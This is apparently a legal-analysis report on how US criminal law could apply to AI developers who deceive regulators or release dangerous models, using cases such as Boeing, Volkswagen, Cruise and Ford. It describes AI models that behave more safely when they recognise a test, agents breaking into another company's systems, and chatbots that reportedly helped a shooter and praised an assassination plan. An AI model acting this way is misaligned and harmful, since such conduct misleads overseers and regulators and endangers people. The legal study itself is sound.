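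Federal law explicitly requires carmakers to report safety defects. In 2015 General Motors admitted that it had failed to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, about an ignition switch that could prevent airbags from inflating. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the company had by then acknowledged 15 deaths. Prosecutors charged the company with concealment under section 1001 and with wire fraud, but agreed to defer the prosecution.

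### Boeing

Boeing's 737 MAX, which airlines began flying in 2017, had a new flight-control system called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could automatically push the plane's nose down. A group at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided how much extra training pilots needed. More demanding simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $1 million per plane, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*.

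The FAA group believed that MCAS worked only during unusual high-speed maneuvers, but Boeing's engineers had extended it to low speeds, such as those just after takeoff. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the group about the speed range, according to *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary for victims. In a January 2017 email quoted in the criminal charge (U.S. Department of Justice, 2021), a Boeing employee told the group to "Delete MCAS" from its training report. Neither the final report nor US airlines' manuals mentioned the system. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

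In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The alleged harm was interference with the FAA's "lawful function" of evaluating MCAS, according to Boeing's agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. Prosecutors did not accuse Boeing of taking money from the FAA or of causing the deaths.

The deal was a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file a charge but agree to drop it if the company meets set conditions. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty. Airlines were to receive $1.77 billion and the victims' families $500 million.

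Prosecutors tried only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX. He discovered the change to MCAS in November 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. That month he messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". None of the three crimes covers a statement the speaker doesn't know is false, so the government's case relied on his failure to correct the record afterwards. The jury considered four counts of wire fraud, on the theory that deceiving the FAA had also deprived airlines of information they needed when they paid for the planes.

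In March 2022 the jury acquitted Forkner on all four counts in less than two hours. According to AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case*, his lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never told him about critical changes and that both Boeing and the FAA were using him as a scapegoat. One juror told FLYING magazine that the affair looked more like a failure of communication by Boeing and the FAA.

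The company's own case continued for four more years. In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor. In May 2025, after President Trump took office, the department instead signed a non-prosecution agreement that required no guilty plea. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) lists its main terms: a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for the families and $455 million for Boeing's compliance, safety and quality programs.

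O'Connor had written in 2023 that this might be the deadliest corporate crime in US history, but he dismissed the charge in November 2025. He explained in *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) that precedent did not let him overrule prosecutors who had acted in good faith. He considered the agreement too weak to protect the flying public. He also called the department's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since Boeing's chief executive and top lawyer had signed a confession. Forkner's acquittal did not change O'Connor's mind, because Forkner's defense was that he was taking the blame for the company's wider failures.

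That does not fully explain the different outcomes. Boeing admitted deceiving the FAA through two of its technical pilots, but a jury acquitted one of them of fraud. Without that admission, prosecutors would have had to prove that some employee intended to deceive, or persuade a court to combine what different employees knew. A prosecutor would face the same problem with an AI developer whose engineers changed a model after another team had described it to the government.

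In March 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' challenges in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). In May it declined to rehear them, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). The government can refile the charge if Boeing breaks the new agreement. Boeing has paid heavily, but no court has convicted the company or any of its employees over the 737 MAX.

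### Volkswagen

Prosecutors had much stronger evidence of intent against Volkswagen. From 2006 its engineers tried to design a diesel engine that met stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides and would still attract buyers. When they failed, they wrote software that recognized the standard driving pattern of a government emissions test. The software ran the car's emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that about 590,000 of these cars were sold in the US.

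According to prosecutors, Jens Hadler, the head of engine development, knew that the cars could not pass emissions tests without the software and approved the project after colleagues disagreed over it at a meeting. In 2012 engineers explained the cheating to two other managers, who encouraged them to keep hiding it. Two years later engineers made the software better at recognizing a test by having it track the angle of the steering wheel. A West Virginia University study then exposed the gap between test and road emissions, and employees spent more than 18 months giving federal and California regulators innocent-sounding technical explanations for it.

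In March 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act; obstruction of justice, for destroying documents; and importing cars using false statements. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Oliver Schmidt, a manager who had dealt with the regulators, pleaded guilty separately and was sentenced to seven years in prison.

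Some AI models also behave differently when they recognize a test. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. If such a model behaves more safely in tests than in ordinary use, its results can mislead a regulator much as Volkswagen's did. But a model can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to cheat and their managers approved it. All three statutes require a guilty state of mind in a person, which the difference in the model's behavior does not prove. Respondeat superior does not supply that state of mind either, because it covers a company's employees, not its software.

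The comparison becomes stronger once employees know that the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. If their own monitoring has shown this and they still tell a regulator that a test score shows how the model ordinarily behaves, they have knowingly made a false statement. If they deliberately train the model to recognize and pass the regulator's tests, the case looks much more like Volkswagen's. Prosecutors would therefore need training records and internal messages as well as the model itself.

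### Cruise

Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors, was the only one of the three that was mainly an AI business. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect her underneath, so it began to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

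The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a recording, but the part with the dragging did not play. NHTSA's rules also required Cruise to file a written report within a day, describing the events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of that report and out of another one ten days after the crash.

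Prosecutors charged Cruise under section 1519 with falsifying a record to influence a federal investigation. In November 2024, Cruise admitted the charge and accepted a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It had separately agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty.

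NHTSA's *Consent Order* in the civil case states that the agency already had the full recording when Cruise filed the first written report. This did not prevent the criminal charge, because section 1519 prohibits falsifying a record with the intent to influence an investigation, even if the attempt fails. An AI developer therefore could not safely assume that attaching the true results makes a false summary harmless.

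The recording does make it less clear what Cruise's employees intended. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to a crime that requires an intent to obstruct or influence. A company may accept such an agreement to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so the case is better evidence of what prosecutors will charge than of what a jury would find.

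### Voluntary testing by the federal government

AI developers have no federal regulator comparable to the FAA. The closest body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. Developers do not need CAISI's approval to release a model, whereas carmakers cannot legally sell a car without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency.

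Lies to CAISI can still fall under section 1001. In United States v. Rodgers (1984), a man falsely told the FBI that his wife had been kidnapped and the Secret Service that she was involved in a plot to kill the president. He argued that the agencies had no "jurisdiction" over the matter, as the statute requires, because they could investigate but not issue binding decisions. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the word covers an agency's official, authorized functions. Testing AI models is one of CAISI's functions.

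If CAISI asked the hypothetical developer for its cyber results, and no statute, regulation or other binding requirement obliged the developer to share them, refusing would probably not be a crime. The developer would have made no false statement, and it would have no duty that made its silence criminal concealment. The refusal might still embarrass the company or lose it government business.

If the developer instead answers that its model "could not carry out a damaging cyberattack, even after jailbreaking", it has made a false statement on a federal matter. The statement is probably material, because it could lead CAISI to test something else first or to reassure other agencies. An employee who knew the true results and helped write the answer could be guilty under section 1001 if prosecutors could also prove willfulness. If two employees planned the answer together to keep CAISI from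 finding the danger, section 371 might also apply. Section 1519 is less certain to apply, because a court would have to decide whether the "proper administration of any matter" within an agency's jurisdiction includes a voluntary testing program.

A selective answer is harder to classify. The developer might hand over three favorable reports and withhold a fourth. It has lied if it says that these are all its cyber results, but not if it says that they are some of them. If it says nothing about whether the set is complete, prosecutors would have to show that it had a duty to disclose the fourth report, and Safavian suggests that answering voluntarily does not create one. The U.S. Department of Justice manual's *914. Concealment--Failure to Disclose* likewise says that section 1001 covers half-truths where there is a duty to speak the truth.

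A Supreme Court ruling on a similar law also favors the developer. In Thompson v. United States (2025), a Chicago politician disputing a debt had said he borrowed $110,000 from a bank. That was the amount of his first loan, but he had later borrowed another $109,000. The Court held that a ban on false statements to influence a federal bank regulator does not cover statements that are misleading but true. The developer might therefore not violate section 1001 by telling CAISI a half-truth, even if telling investors the same thing could be securities fraud.

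The developer would still face some risk. Liability under section 371 depends on whether the means were dishonest, so a prosecutor could argue that a carefully arranged set of reports was a trick even if every sentence was true. The developer's agreement with CAISI might also promise complete results. It is unsettled whether such a promise creates the kind of duty that section 1001 requires, since courts have usually looked for duties in laws, regulations and forms.

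### Questions from Congress and other agencies

Section 1001 covers false statements to Congress only in administrative matters, such as payments and employment, and in investigations or reviews conducted under the authority of a committee or another congressional body in line with its rules. A false reply to a committee's inquiry is covered, but a false reply to a single senator acting alone may not be.

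A false written reply to Congress can violate section 1001 even if it is not testimony. Michael Cohen, Donald Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty to violating it in 2018. He had written to two congressional committees that plans for a Trump Tower in Moscow ended in January 2016, when he had continued to work on them for months afterward. An AI company's letter about its safety tests could create the same risk, especially if its lawyers and policy staff drafted it without checking with the evaluators, and someone who knew it was false then approved it.

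A company can generally ignore a letter requesting information but not a valid subpoena, although it can challenge a subpoena in court or negotiate its scope. Agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI developers, can also compel companies to answer. Destroying test logs to defeat such a demand would be a much clearer case under section 1519 than giving CAISI a misleading answer. Some states now require AI developers to file safety information, but a false filing with a state agency would normally fall under state law because the federal statutes protect federal functions.

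### Assurances in government contracts

The False Claims Act, a civil law, also applies when a federal agency buys access to a model. It makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment, or knowingly uses a false record or statement that is material to such a claim. The Act treats recklessness and deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The nuclear contractor faced triple damages under this Act.

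If the contract requires the hypothetical developer to disclose severe cyber dangers and the developer hides one, its later invoices to the agency could be false claims even if every number on them is correct. In Universal Health Services v. Escobar (2016), a health clinic had billed a public insurance program for treatment by staff who lacked the required qualifications. The Supreme Court held that a bill can be false if its specific claims about a service are misleading because it omits that the provider broke an important requirement.

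The Court also set a demanding test for whether a requirement is important enough to be material. If the government knows that a contractor has broken a requirement and pays anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An AI developer could use this argument if the agency had learned of the danger from CAISI and kept using the model. The developer would also have a good defense if the contract did not mention safety testing and the developer implied nothing about it in its invoices.

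The Justice Department has already used the False Claims Act over security flaws in products that otherwise worked. In July 2025 Illumina, a maker of genetic sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle claims that it had sold federal agencies systems with weak software security while assuring them that the systems met cybersecurity standards. The government did not rely on any breach having occurred. Illumina did not admit the claims, so the case does not establish that they were valid. Still, an AI developer that hid a known danger from an agency would be open to a similar claim.

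A former employee started the Illumina case. The Act lets a private person who knows of a fraud sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. An employee of the hypothetical developer could sue this way only if the deception was connected to federal money. A lie in a public system card would not be enough by itself, even if it concerned a greater danger.

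### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

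A signatory that decides next year not to hire an auditor will have broken its promise, but that alone is not a federal crime. The accord creates no legal duty, and a promise the company meant to keep was not a lie. If the company tells a federal official that an auditor has reviewed its cyber tests when none has, however, it has made a false claim about the past. Section 1001 can apply to that claim even though the company was free not to hire the auditor.

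A promise can be a false statement if the speaker never intended to keep it. In United States v. Shah (1995), the Fifth Circuit applied section 1001 to a bidder for a government contract who had promised not to disclose his prices to competitors before the bids were opened. A prosecutor using that reasoning against a signatory would need evidence of what its executives intended when they signed, such as a message saying they had no plans to appoint an auditor.

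## Ignoring a known danger that kills: Ford, PG&E and Massey Energy

The charges discussed so far all depend on deception. If the hypothetical developer had released its model without saying anything false, prosecutors would have to charge it over the danger itself. After a death, they would look first at reckless homicide and involuntary manslaughter, which punish causing a death without intending to. States define these crimes differently. Indiana's reckless homicide law requires that the defendant consciously disregarded the danger. In California, criminal negligence is enough for involuntary manslaughter, meaning carelessness so extreme that it shows indifference to human life, even if the defendant didn't notice the danger.

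### Ford

In August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Ford Pinto from behind on a highway in northern Indiana. The car burst into flames, and the three teenagers in it died of their burns. A grand jury indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide. The case tested a 1977 state law that allowed criminal charges against companies, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge rules that verdict in Pinto case is up to jury*.

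Prosecutors said Ford had known that the fuel tank was unsafe and sold the car anyway. Harley Copp, a former senior Ford engineer, testified that passengers could survive a rear collision at 40 to 50 miles per hour without serious injury, but that Ford had saved money by designing the tank to withstand only 20. *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025), a local history page that reprints press reports from the time, also reports that a former head of NHTSA testified for the defense that the Pinto was no more likely to catch fire than other small cars of its year. The defense also relied on a hospital orderly, who said one of the victims had told him that the car was standing still when the van hit it, which suggested a more violent crash than prosecutors had claimed.

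The judge kept the jury from seeing Ford's crash tests on earlier Pintos and other documents that the prosecutor considered crucial. He also limited the question of recklessness to whether Ford had pursued a recall too slowly in the 41 days before the crash, according to *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017).

In March 1980 the jury acquitted Ford. Jurors later said they thought the company had been negligent, but that its conduct did not meet the definition in the homicide law. Two years earlier, a California jury in a civil case had awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a passenger burned in another Pinto. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million.

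Soon after the verdict, the law professor Richard Epstein argued in *Is Pinto a Criminal?* (1980) that prosecutors should never have brought the case. Civil law expects carmakers to weigh the cost of a safety feature against the injuries it would prevent, so he thought it wrong to treat the same calculation as proof of a crime. In his view, recklessness depended on what Ford's own staff believed. If Ford's chief engineer on the Pinto sincerely thought the tank's position was safe, an outside expert's view that it belonged elsewhere was no evidence of recklessness. This test is stricter than the usual one, which lets the jury decide whether a known risk was justified.

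Prosecutors kept charging companies with homicide after the acquittal. Maakestad (1987), in *Redefining Corporate Crime*, counted more such cases pending in state courts than the country had tried until then. But the vast majority concerned deaths at work, where the employer controls the site and its equipment, whereas a manufacturer has usually lost control of its product by the time somebody dies.

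### PG&E

Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), a California utility, had clearer warnings than Ford. In 2007 one of its engineers asked for $800,000 to replace part of an aging power line in the Sierra foothills, writing that the probability of failure was "imminent". The company allocated $200,000, then canceled the work in 2009. Five towers on the line collapsed in 2012, and PG&E did not carry out the inspections that an engineer recommended afterwards. In November 2018 a worn hook on another of the line's towers broke, starting the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and nearly destroyed the town of Paradise.

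In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire, according to KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire*. PG&E was fined the maximum of $3.5 million, a tiny fraction of the $25.5 billion in wildfire settlements it reached through bankruptcy. Prosecutors considered charging individuals but decided they lacked the evidence.

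The case shows that a company can be guilty of homicide for leaving a known danger in place, but PG&E pleaded guilty, so prosecutors never had to prove it at trial. The company was trying to leave bankruptcy, which gave it reasons to settle unrelated to the strength of the evidence. Prosecutors also charged no individuals. The warnings and decisions stretched over more than ten years, which makes it hard to show that any one manager understood the whole danger and chose to ignore it. The hypothetical developer's evaluation and release would probably be much closer together.

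### Massey Energy

An explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners in April 2010. Massey Energy owned the mine, and its chairman and chief executive, Don Blankenship, supervised it closely. Federal inspectors recorded 549 safety violations there in 2009. Many involved poor ventilation and the build-up of combustible material, both of which contributed to the disaster.

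The Fourth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Blankenship* (2017) describes what Blankenship knew, taking the evidence in the light most favorable to the government. He received daily reports of the violations, and a senior safety official at Massey warned him that they posed serious risks. He told the mine's manager that it was "cheaper to break the safety laws and pay the fines" than to comply. Less than two months before the explosion, Massey cut the mine's staff, although employees had told him that understaffing was a major cause of the violations.

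Prosecutors charged Blankenship with conspiring to violate mine-safety rules and deceive mine inspectors, and with lying to the SEC and investors about Massey's safety record. They did not charge him with the deaths. In 2015 a jury convicted him only of conspiring to willfully violate the safety rules, a misdemeanor, and acquitted him of the deception charges, which were felonies (Maryland Appellate Blog's *Fourth Circuit delves into the conundrum of willfulness* (2017)). The judge imposed the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

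Blankenship argued on appeal that the trial judge had let the jury convict him for mere recklessness when the law required him to have acted "willfully". The Fourth Circuit held that, under this statute, reckless disregard for whether an action would break a safety rule counts as willfulness. It also rejected his argument that he had only made difficult business decisions about production and safety, because Congress wrote the law to stop mine owners from treating fines as a cost of production. The court upheld the conviction again in 2021, although the government had improperly withheld documents from the defense, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Blankenship, No. 20-6330* (2021).

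### Uber

Prosecutors have also declined to charge a company over a death involving AI. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The backup driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and only the driver faced charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

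Just Security takes the decision as a sign that makers of autonomous technology are hard to hold criminally liable unless they could clearly foresee the harm or disregarded a known risk. That may be right, but the decision sets no precedent, and prosecutors made it eight months before federal safety investigators published their conclusions. The investigators mainly blamed the driver but also found that Uber had assessed safety risks inadequately and supervised its drivers poorly. An AI developer could benefit from the same tendency to blame the person most directly involved, especially if that person were a hacker.

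### Why most homicide charges come from the states

Federal law has no general crime of endangering the public. Homicide has traditionally been a matter of state law, as Multinational Monitor (1987) noted when it called for federal law covering dangerous corporations. The main federal manslaughter statute (18 U.S.C. 1112) covers killings in places under special federal jurisdiction, such as military bases and American ships at sea. Another statute punishes fatal negligence in running a ship, and BP pleaded guilty to 11 counts under it after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Neither statute would ordinarily apply if a cyberattack led to a patient's death in a city hospital.

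A state can usually prosecute a homicide if the victim died there, even if the defendant made its decisions elsewhere. A developer based in San Francisco could therefore face charges in Indiana, or in several states if an attack killed people in all of them.

Many states also punish reckless endangerment, which requires a serious risk to other people but no death. The grand jury in the Pinto case indicted Ford for a version of this crime too, but the trial covered only the homicide counts. Epstein objected that such a charge makes the sale of every similar car a crime, whether or not anyone gets hurt. By the same logic, a state could charge an AI developer for releasing a dangerous model even if no attack had happened yet. This would be a novel use of the law, and prosecutors would have to show that the release itself put people in danger, even though the danger depended on someone else choosing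 to attack them.

### The advantage of a specific safety rule

Prosecutors had an easier task in the Massey case than in the Ford case. Federal rules set detailed safety requirements for mines, so the jury did not have to decide for itself how much ventilation was enough. The inspectors' citations showed that Massey had broken the rules and that Blankenship knew it. And since the crime was conspiring to break the rules, prosecutors did not need to prove that any particular violation had killed the miners.

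Ford, by contrast, had met every federal safety standard that applied when it built the car. Denny Gioia, who headed Ford's recall office in the early 1970s, told Corporate Crime Reporter that he favored criminal prosecution of companies that violate regulations, and that he thought both the Ford prosecution and the acquittal were justified (*Penn State's Denny Gioia and The Homicide Prosecution Of Ford Motor Company*).

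When federal prosecutors cannot charge a company with manslaughter, they can sometimes charge it with breaking a specific safety rule. After a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, in 2010 and killed eight people, they charged the company with violating pipeline-safety rules, and a jury convicted it of several felonies in 2016. However, the punishment for such violations may bear little relation to the harm. Blankenship faced at most a year in prison for his part in running a mine where 29 people died.

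No federal rule specifies which cyber safeguards an AI model must have before release. California's SB 53 imposes duties on large developers, but its penalties are civil. Prosecutors would therefore have to ask a jury to decide what counted as safe enough, much as prosecutors did in the Ford case.

### Executives who did not know

For some federal crimes, prosecutors can convict an executive without proving a guilty mind. In United States v. Dotterweich (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the general manager of a drug company that had shipped mislabeled and substandard medicine, although prosecutors had not shown that he knew about the shipments. In United States v. Park (1975), the Court also upheld the conviction of the chief executive of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors had twice warned the company about rodents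 in its warehouses, and Maakestad notes that the executive apparently told a subordinate to deal with the problem each time.

Under this responsible-officer doctrine, an executive is guilty if he had the authority to prevent or correct a violation and failed to do so. He has a defense if he was powerless to prevent it. The penalties are usually light. Park's fine was $250, though two egg-company executives received three months in jail after a 2010 salmonella outbreak.

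The doctrine could reach an AI executive who says that nobody told him about a failed safety test, but only if there was an underlying violation for him to answer for. Dotterweich and Park were both prosecuted under food and drug law, which makes it a misdemeanor to ship a contaminated or mislabeled product whatever the shipper's state of mind. Courts have applied the doctrine under some other public-welfare laws, including environmental ones, but Congress has passed no comparable law on general-purpose AI models. An AI product that the FDA regulates as a medical device would be an exception.

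### The hypothetical developer after a fatal cyberattack

Suppose the developer releases the model, and a user gets around the safeguards and uses it to attack a hospital's computers. Doctors lose access to vital equipment and a patient dies. A state prosecutor charges the developer with reckless homicide.

The evaluation shows that the company knew of a danger. A prosecutor would find it harder to prove that the people who approved the release knew somebody might die, because the evaluators' prediction did not mention deaths. A jury could infer that executives understood that people can die when a hospital or power grid fails, and an employee's memo saying so would make that inference much stronger. In California, the prosecutor could avoid some of this difficulty by charging manslaughter based on criminal negligence.

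Next, the prosecutor must show that the company disregarded the risk. The developer would reply that it added safeguards. If the executives agreed with their employees that the safeguards were poor, the safeguards would resemble PG&E's $200,000, a response the company knew was too small for the problem. If the executives had reasonable grounds to disagree, their position would be closer to that of Ford's chief engineer. The false public statement could be important evidence of disregard even if it was not itself a crime, since a company has little reason to hide a danger it believes it has fixed.

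To argue that the release was not a gross departure from ordinary care, the developer would compare itself with its rivals, much as Ford benefited from evidence that other carmakers put their fuel tanks in the same place. That defense would be weak if rivals had delayed their models or restricted access to them after similar results. The developer's own safety policy could also hurt it, because a promise not to release a model in these circumstances would help define ordinary care.

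Causation is probably the hardest element to prove. The prosecutor must show that the patient would have survived without the attack. After ransomware disrupted a hospital in Düsseldorf in 2020, German prosecutors investigated the death of a woman whose ambulance had to go to another city, but they could not establish that the delay had killed her. The prosecutor in the hypothetical case must also show that the attack would have failed without this model. An experienced hacker might have succeeded alone or with a rival's model.

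Even if the model was essential, the developer would argue that the hacker's crime broke the legal connection between the release and the death. Courts often accept this argument when the later crime was unforeseeable, but a defendant who should have expected the crime may still be responsible. Jennifer and James Crumbley bought their son a handgun before he killed four students at his Michigan high school in 2021. In 2023 a state appeals court let manslaughter charges against the parents proceed, reasoning that a jury could find his attack foreseeable. Separate juries convicted them in 2024, and they appealed.

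The Crumbleys had warnings about one person, including a disturbing drawing that his school showed them on the morning of the shooting. An AI developer may have millions of users and no idea which are dangerous. The developer could also cite a New York case over a 1976 explosion that killed six workers at a Warner-Lambert chewing-gum factory. Maakestad reports that the court dismissed the homicide charges because the defendants, though they knew something might explode, could not have foreseen what actually set off the explosion.

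If the attacker used the same kind of jailbreak and the same kind of attack as the testers, the prosecutor's best answer would be that the company had foreseen, from its evaluation, almost everything about the crime except who would commit it. Without such a close match, a court might well dismiss the charge. Charging the developer with helping the attacker would not easily avoid the problem, because accomplice liability requires intent, an issue that Florida's investigation of OpenAI also raises.

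### A proposed crime of failing to prevent harm

In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), Darryl Slabe argues that Congress should create a new offense instead of stretching existing ones. Slabe is a research fellow at ERA Cambridge who previously worked on workplace manslaughter laws in Australia. His immediate concern was OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. He thought no existing crime clearly fitted what the company had done.

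Under Slabe's proposal, prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by law, and that the defendant had developed and deployed the system. Deployment would include use inside the company. Prosecutors would not have to prove anyone's mental state. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the system from causing such harm, or from materially assisting or encouraging it. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offense with the burden of proof reversed.

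He based it on a 2023 British law, under which a large organization commits a crime if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless the organization had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. As an American precedent, he cites the federal crime of willfully failing to maintain an adequate program against money laundering, to which TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024. Unlike that crime, his would not require willfulness.

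Slabe rejects strict criminal liability, under which the developer would be guilty however careful it had been. The Supreme Court has largely confined such liability to regulatory offenses with modest penalties. He also thinks that convictions would carry less moral weight if a company could be convicted after doing everything right, and that the threat would discourage useful work on AI. Transporting nuclear waste has one narrow purpose, so society loses little if the threat deters some of it, but he does not think the same is true of AI. He is more sympathetic to strict liability in civil cases, where the aim is to compensate victims.

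For the hypothetical developer, the offense would remove most of the argument about who knew what. The trial would focus on the safeguards, and a company whose own staff expected them to fail would struggle to prove that they were reasonable. The offense's treatment of the hacker's role is less clear. Slabe's first element requires conduct by the AI system that "caused" the harm, but elsewhere he says prosecutors must prove that the system caused it or materially contributed to it. A statute would have to choose between these tests, because the weaker one would make it much easier to convict a developer after a user's attack.

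A more basic objection is that the offense would not give companies fair notice. Epstein made this complaint about the Pinto trial, where jurors had to decide how safe a car should be. The objection is stronger for AI safeguards, which change quickly and have few agreed standards. Official guidance would help, and the British government has published some for its fraud offense. A court would also have to consider whether it is fair to make a company prove its own innocence. The Supreme Court has allowed states to put the burden of proving some defenses on the accused, as in Patterson v. New York (1977), but critics could argue that Slabe's defense covers the whole question of whether the company was at fault.

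The British offense also requires that somebody committed fraud, whereas Slabe's requires no underlying crime. He sees this as an advantage because an AI system cannot have a guilty mind. But the harm threshold would then have to separate serious accidents from ordinary failures, and he does not say where to set it.

Slabe does not expect many convictions, but he hopes the threat of prosecution would make developers take better precautions. The offense would be complete only once the harm had happened, though, so an employee who read the evaluation before release would still have no crime of this kind to report.

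## Crimes committed by users: Florida's investigation of OpenAI

A prosecutor might also argue that a developer helped a user commit a crime. An accomplice is guilty of the same offense as the person who carries it out, so a company could in theory face a murder charge over a killing that none of its employees took part in. In April 2026, Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on this theory. *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability for Developers* (Ramsden and Loring, 2026) calls it one of the first public attempts by a US state to explore an AI developer's criminal liability for violence by a user.

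### What the chat records show

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Phoenix Ikner faces two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted murder, and prosecutors plan to seek the death penalty, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*. The court has scheduled his trial for June 8, 2027.

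Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT became public about a year after the shooting. WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026) reports that ChatGPT told him the student union would be most crowded between 11:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m. It also explained how to take the safety off his shotgun, three minutes before the first shot at 11:57. He asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university and how many victims it usually takes to attract media attention, according to WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, has sued OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, she says in her complaint that ChatGPT told him "if children are involved, even 2-3 victims can draw more attention".

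Many people have innocent reasons to ask when a student union is busy or how a shotgun's safety works. The questions look much more suspicious together, so a jury would want to know whether Ikner asked them in one conversation or in several unconnected ones. State Attorney Jack Campbell has declined to discuss the ChatGPT evidence before Ikner's trial, and no court has yet tested these accounts.

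### Florida's theory

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, began looking into OpenAI in early April 2026 and announced on April 21 that the state's Office of Statewide Prosecution had opened a criminal investigation. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," he said in his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*. He was relying on Florida's law on principals, which makes anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as guilty as the person who commits it, provided that someone commits or attempts the crime.

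Uthmeier's comparison leaves out the accomplice's state of mind. Florida's standard jury instructions require that an accomplice consciously intended the crime to happen and said or did something meant to help. A person who answered Ikner's questions would be guilty of murder only if they wanted the shooting to succeed. Someone who answered the question about the shotgun without suspecting anything would have committed no crime.

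ChatGPT is also not a person, and the law does not treat software as having a guilty mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses the British case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he intended to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called the plan "very wise". Police arrested Chail in 2021 with a crossbow. The judge who sentenced him found that the chatbot's encouragement contributed to his crime but did not decide whether the chatbot was culpable. Krook thinks a human who said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

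Florida's prosecutors would therefore have to prove that somebody at OpenAI had the necessary intent. Uthmeier has acknowledged that the case is in "uncharted territory". He said he would look at the company's internal policies and training materials before deciding whether it might be criminally liable, according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and internal training materials on users who threaten to harm others or themselves, and on cooperation with the police. It requested materials from March 2024 to April 2026, along with the date of every change. The state also demanded organization charts, a list of the employees working on ChatGPT, and OpenAI's public statements about the shooting. The charts and the list could help prosecutors find out who made the relevant decisions.

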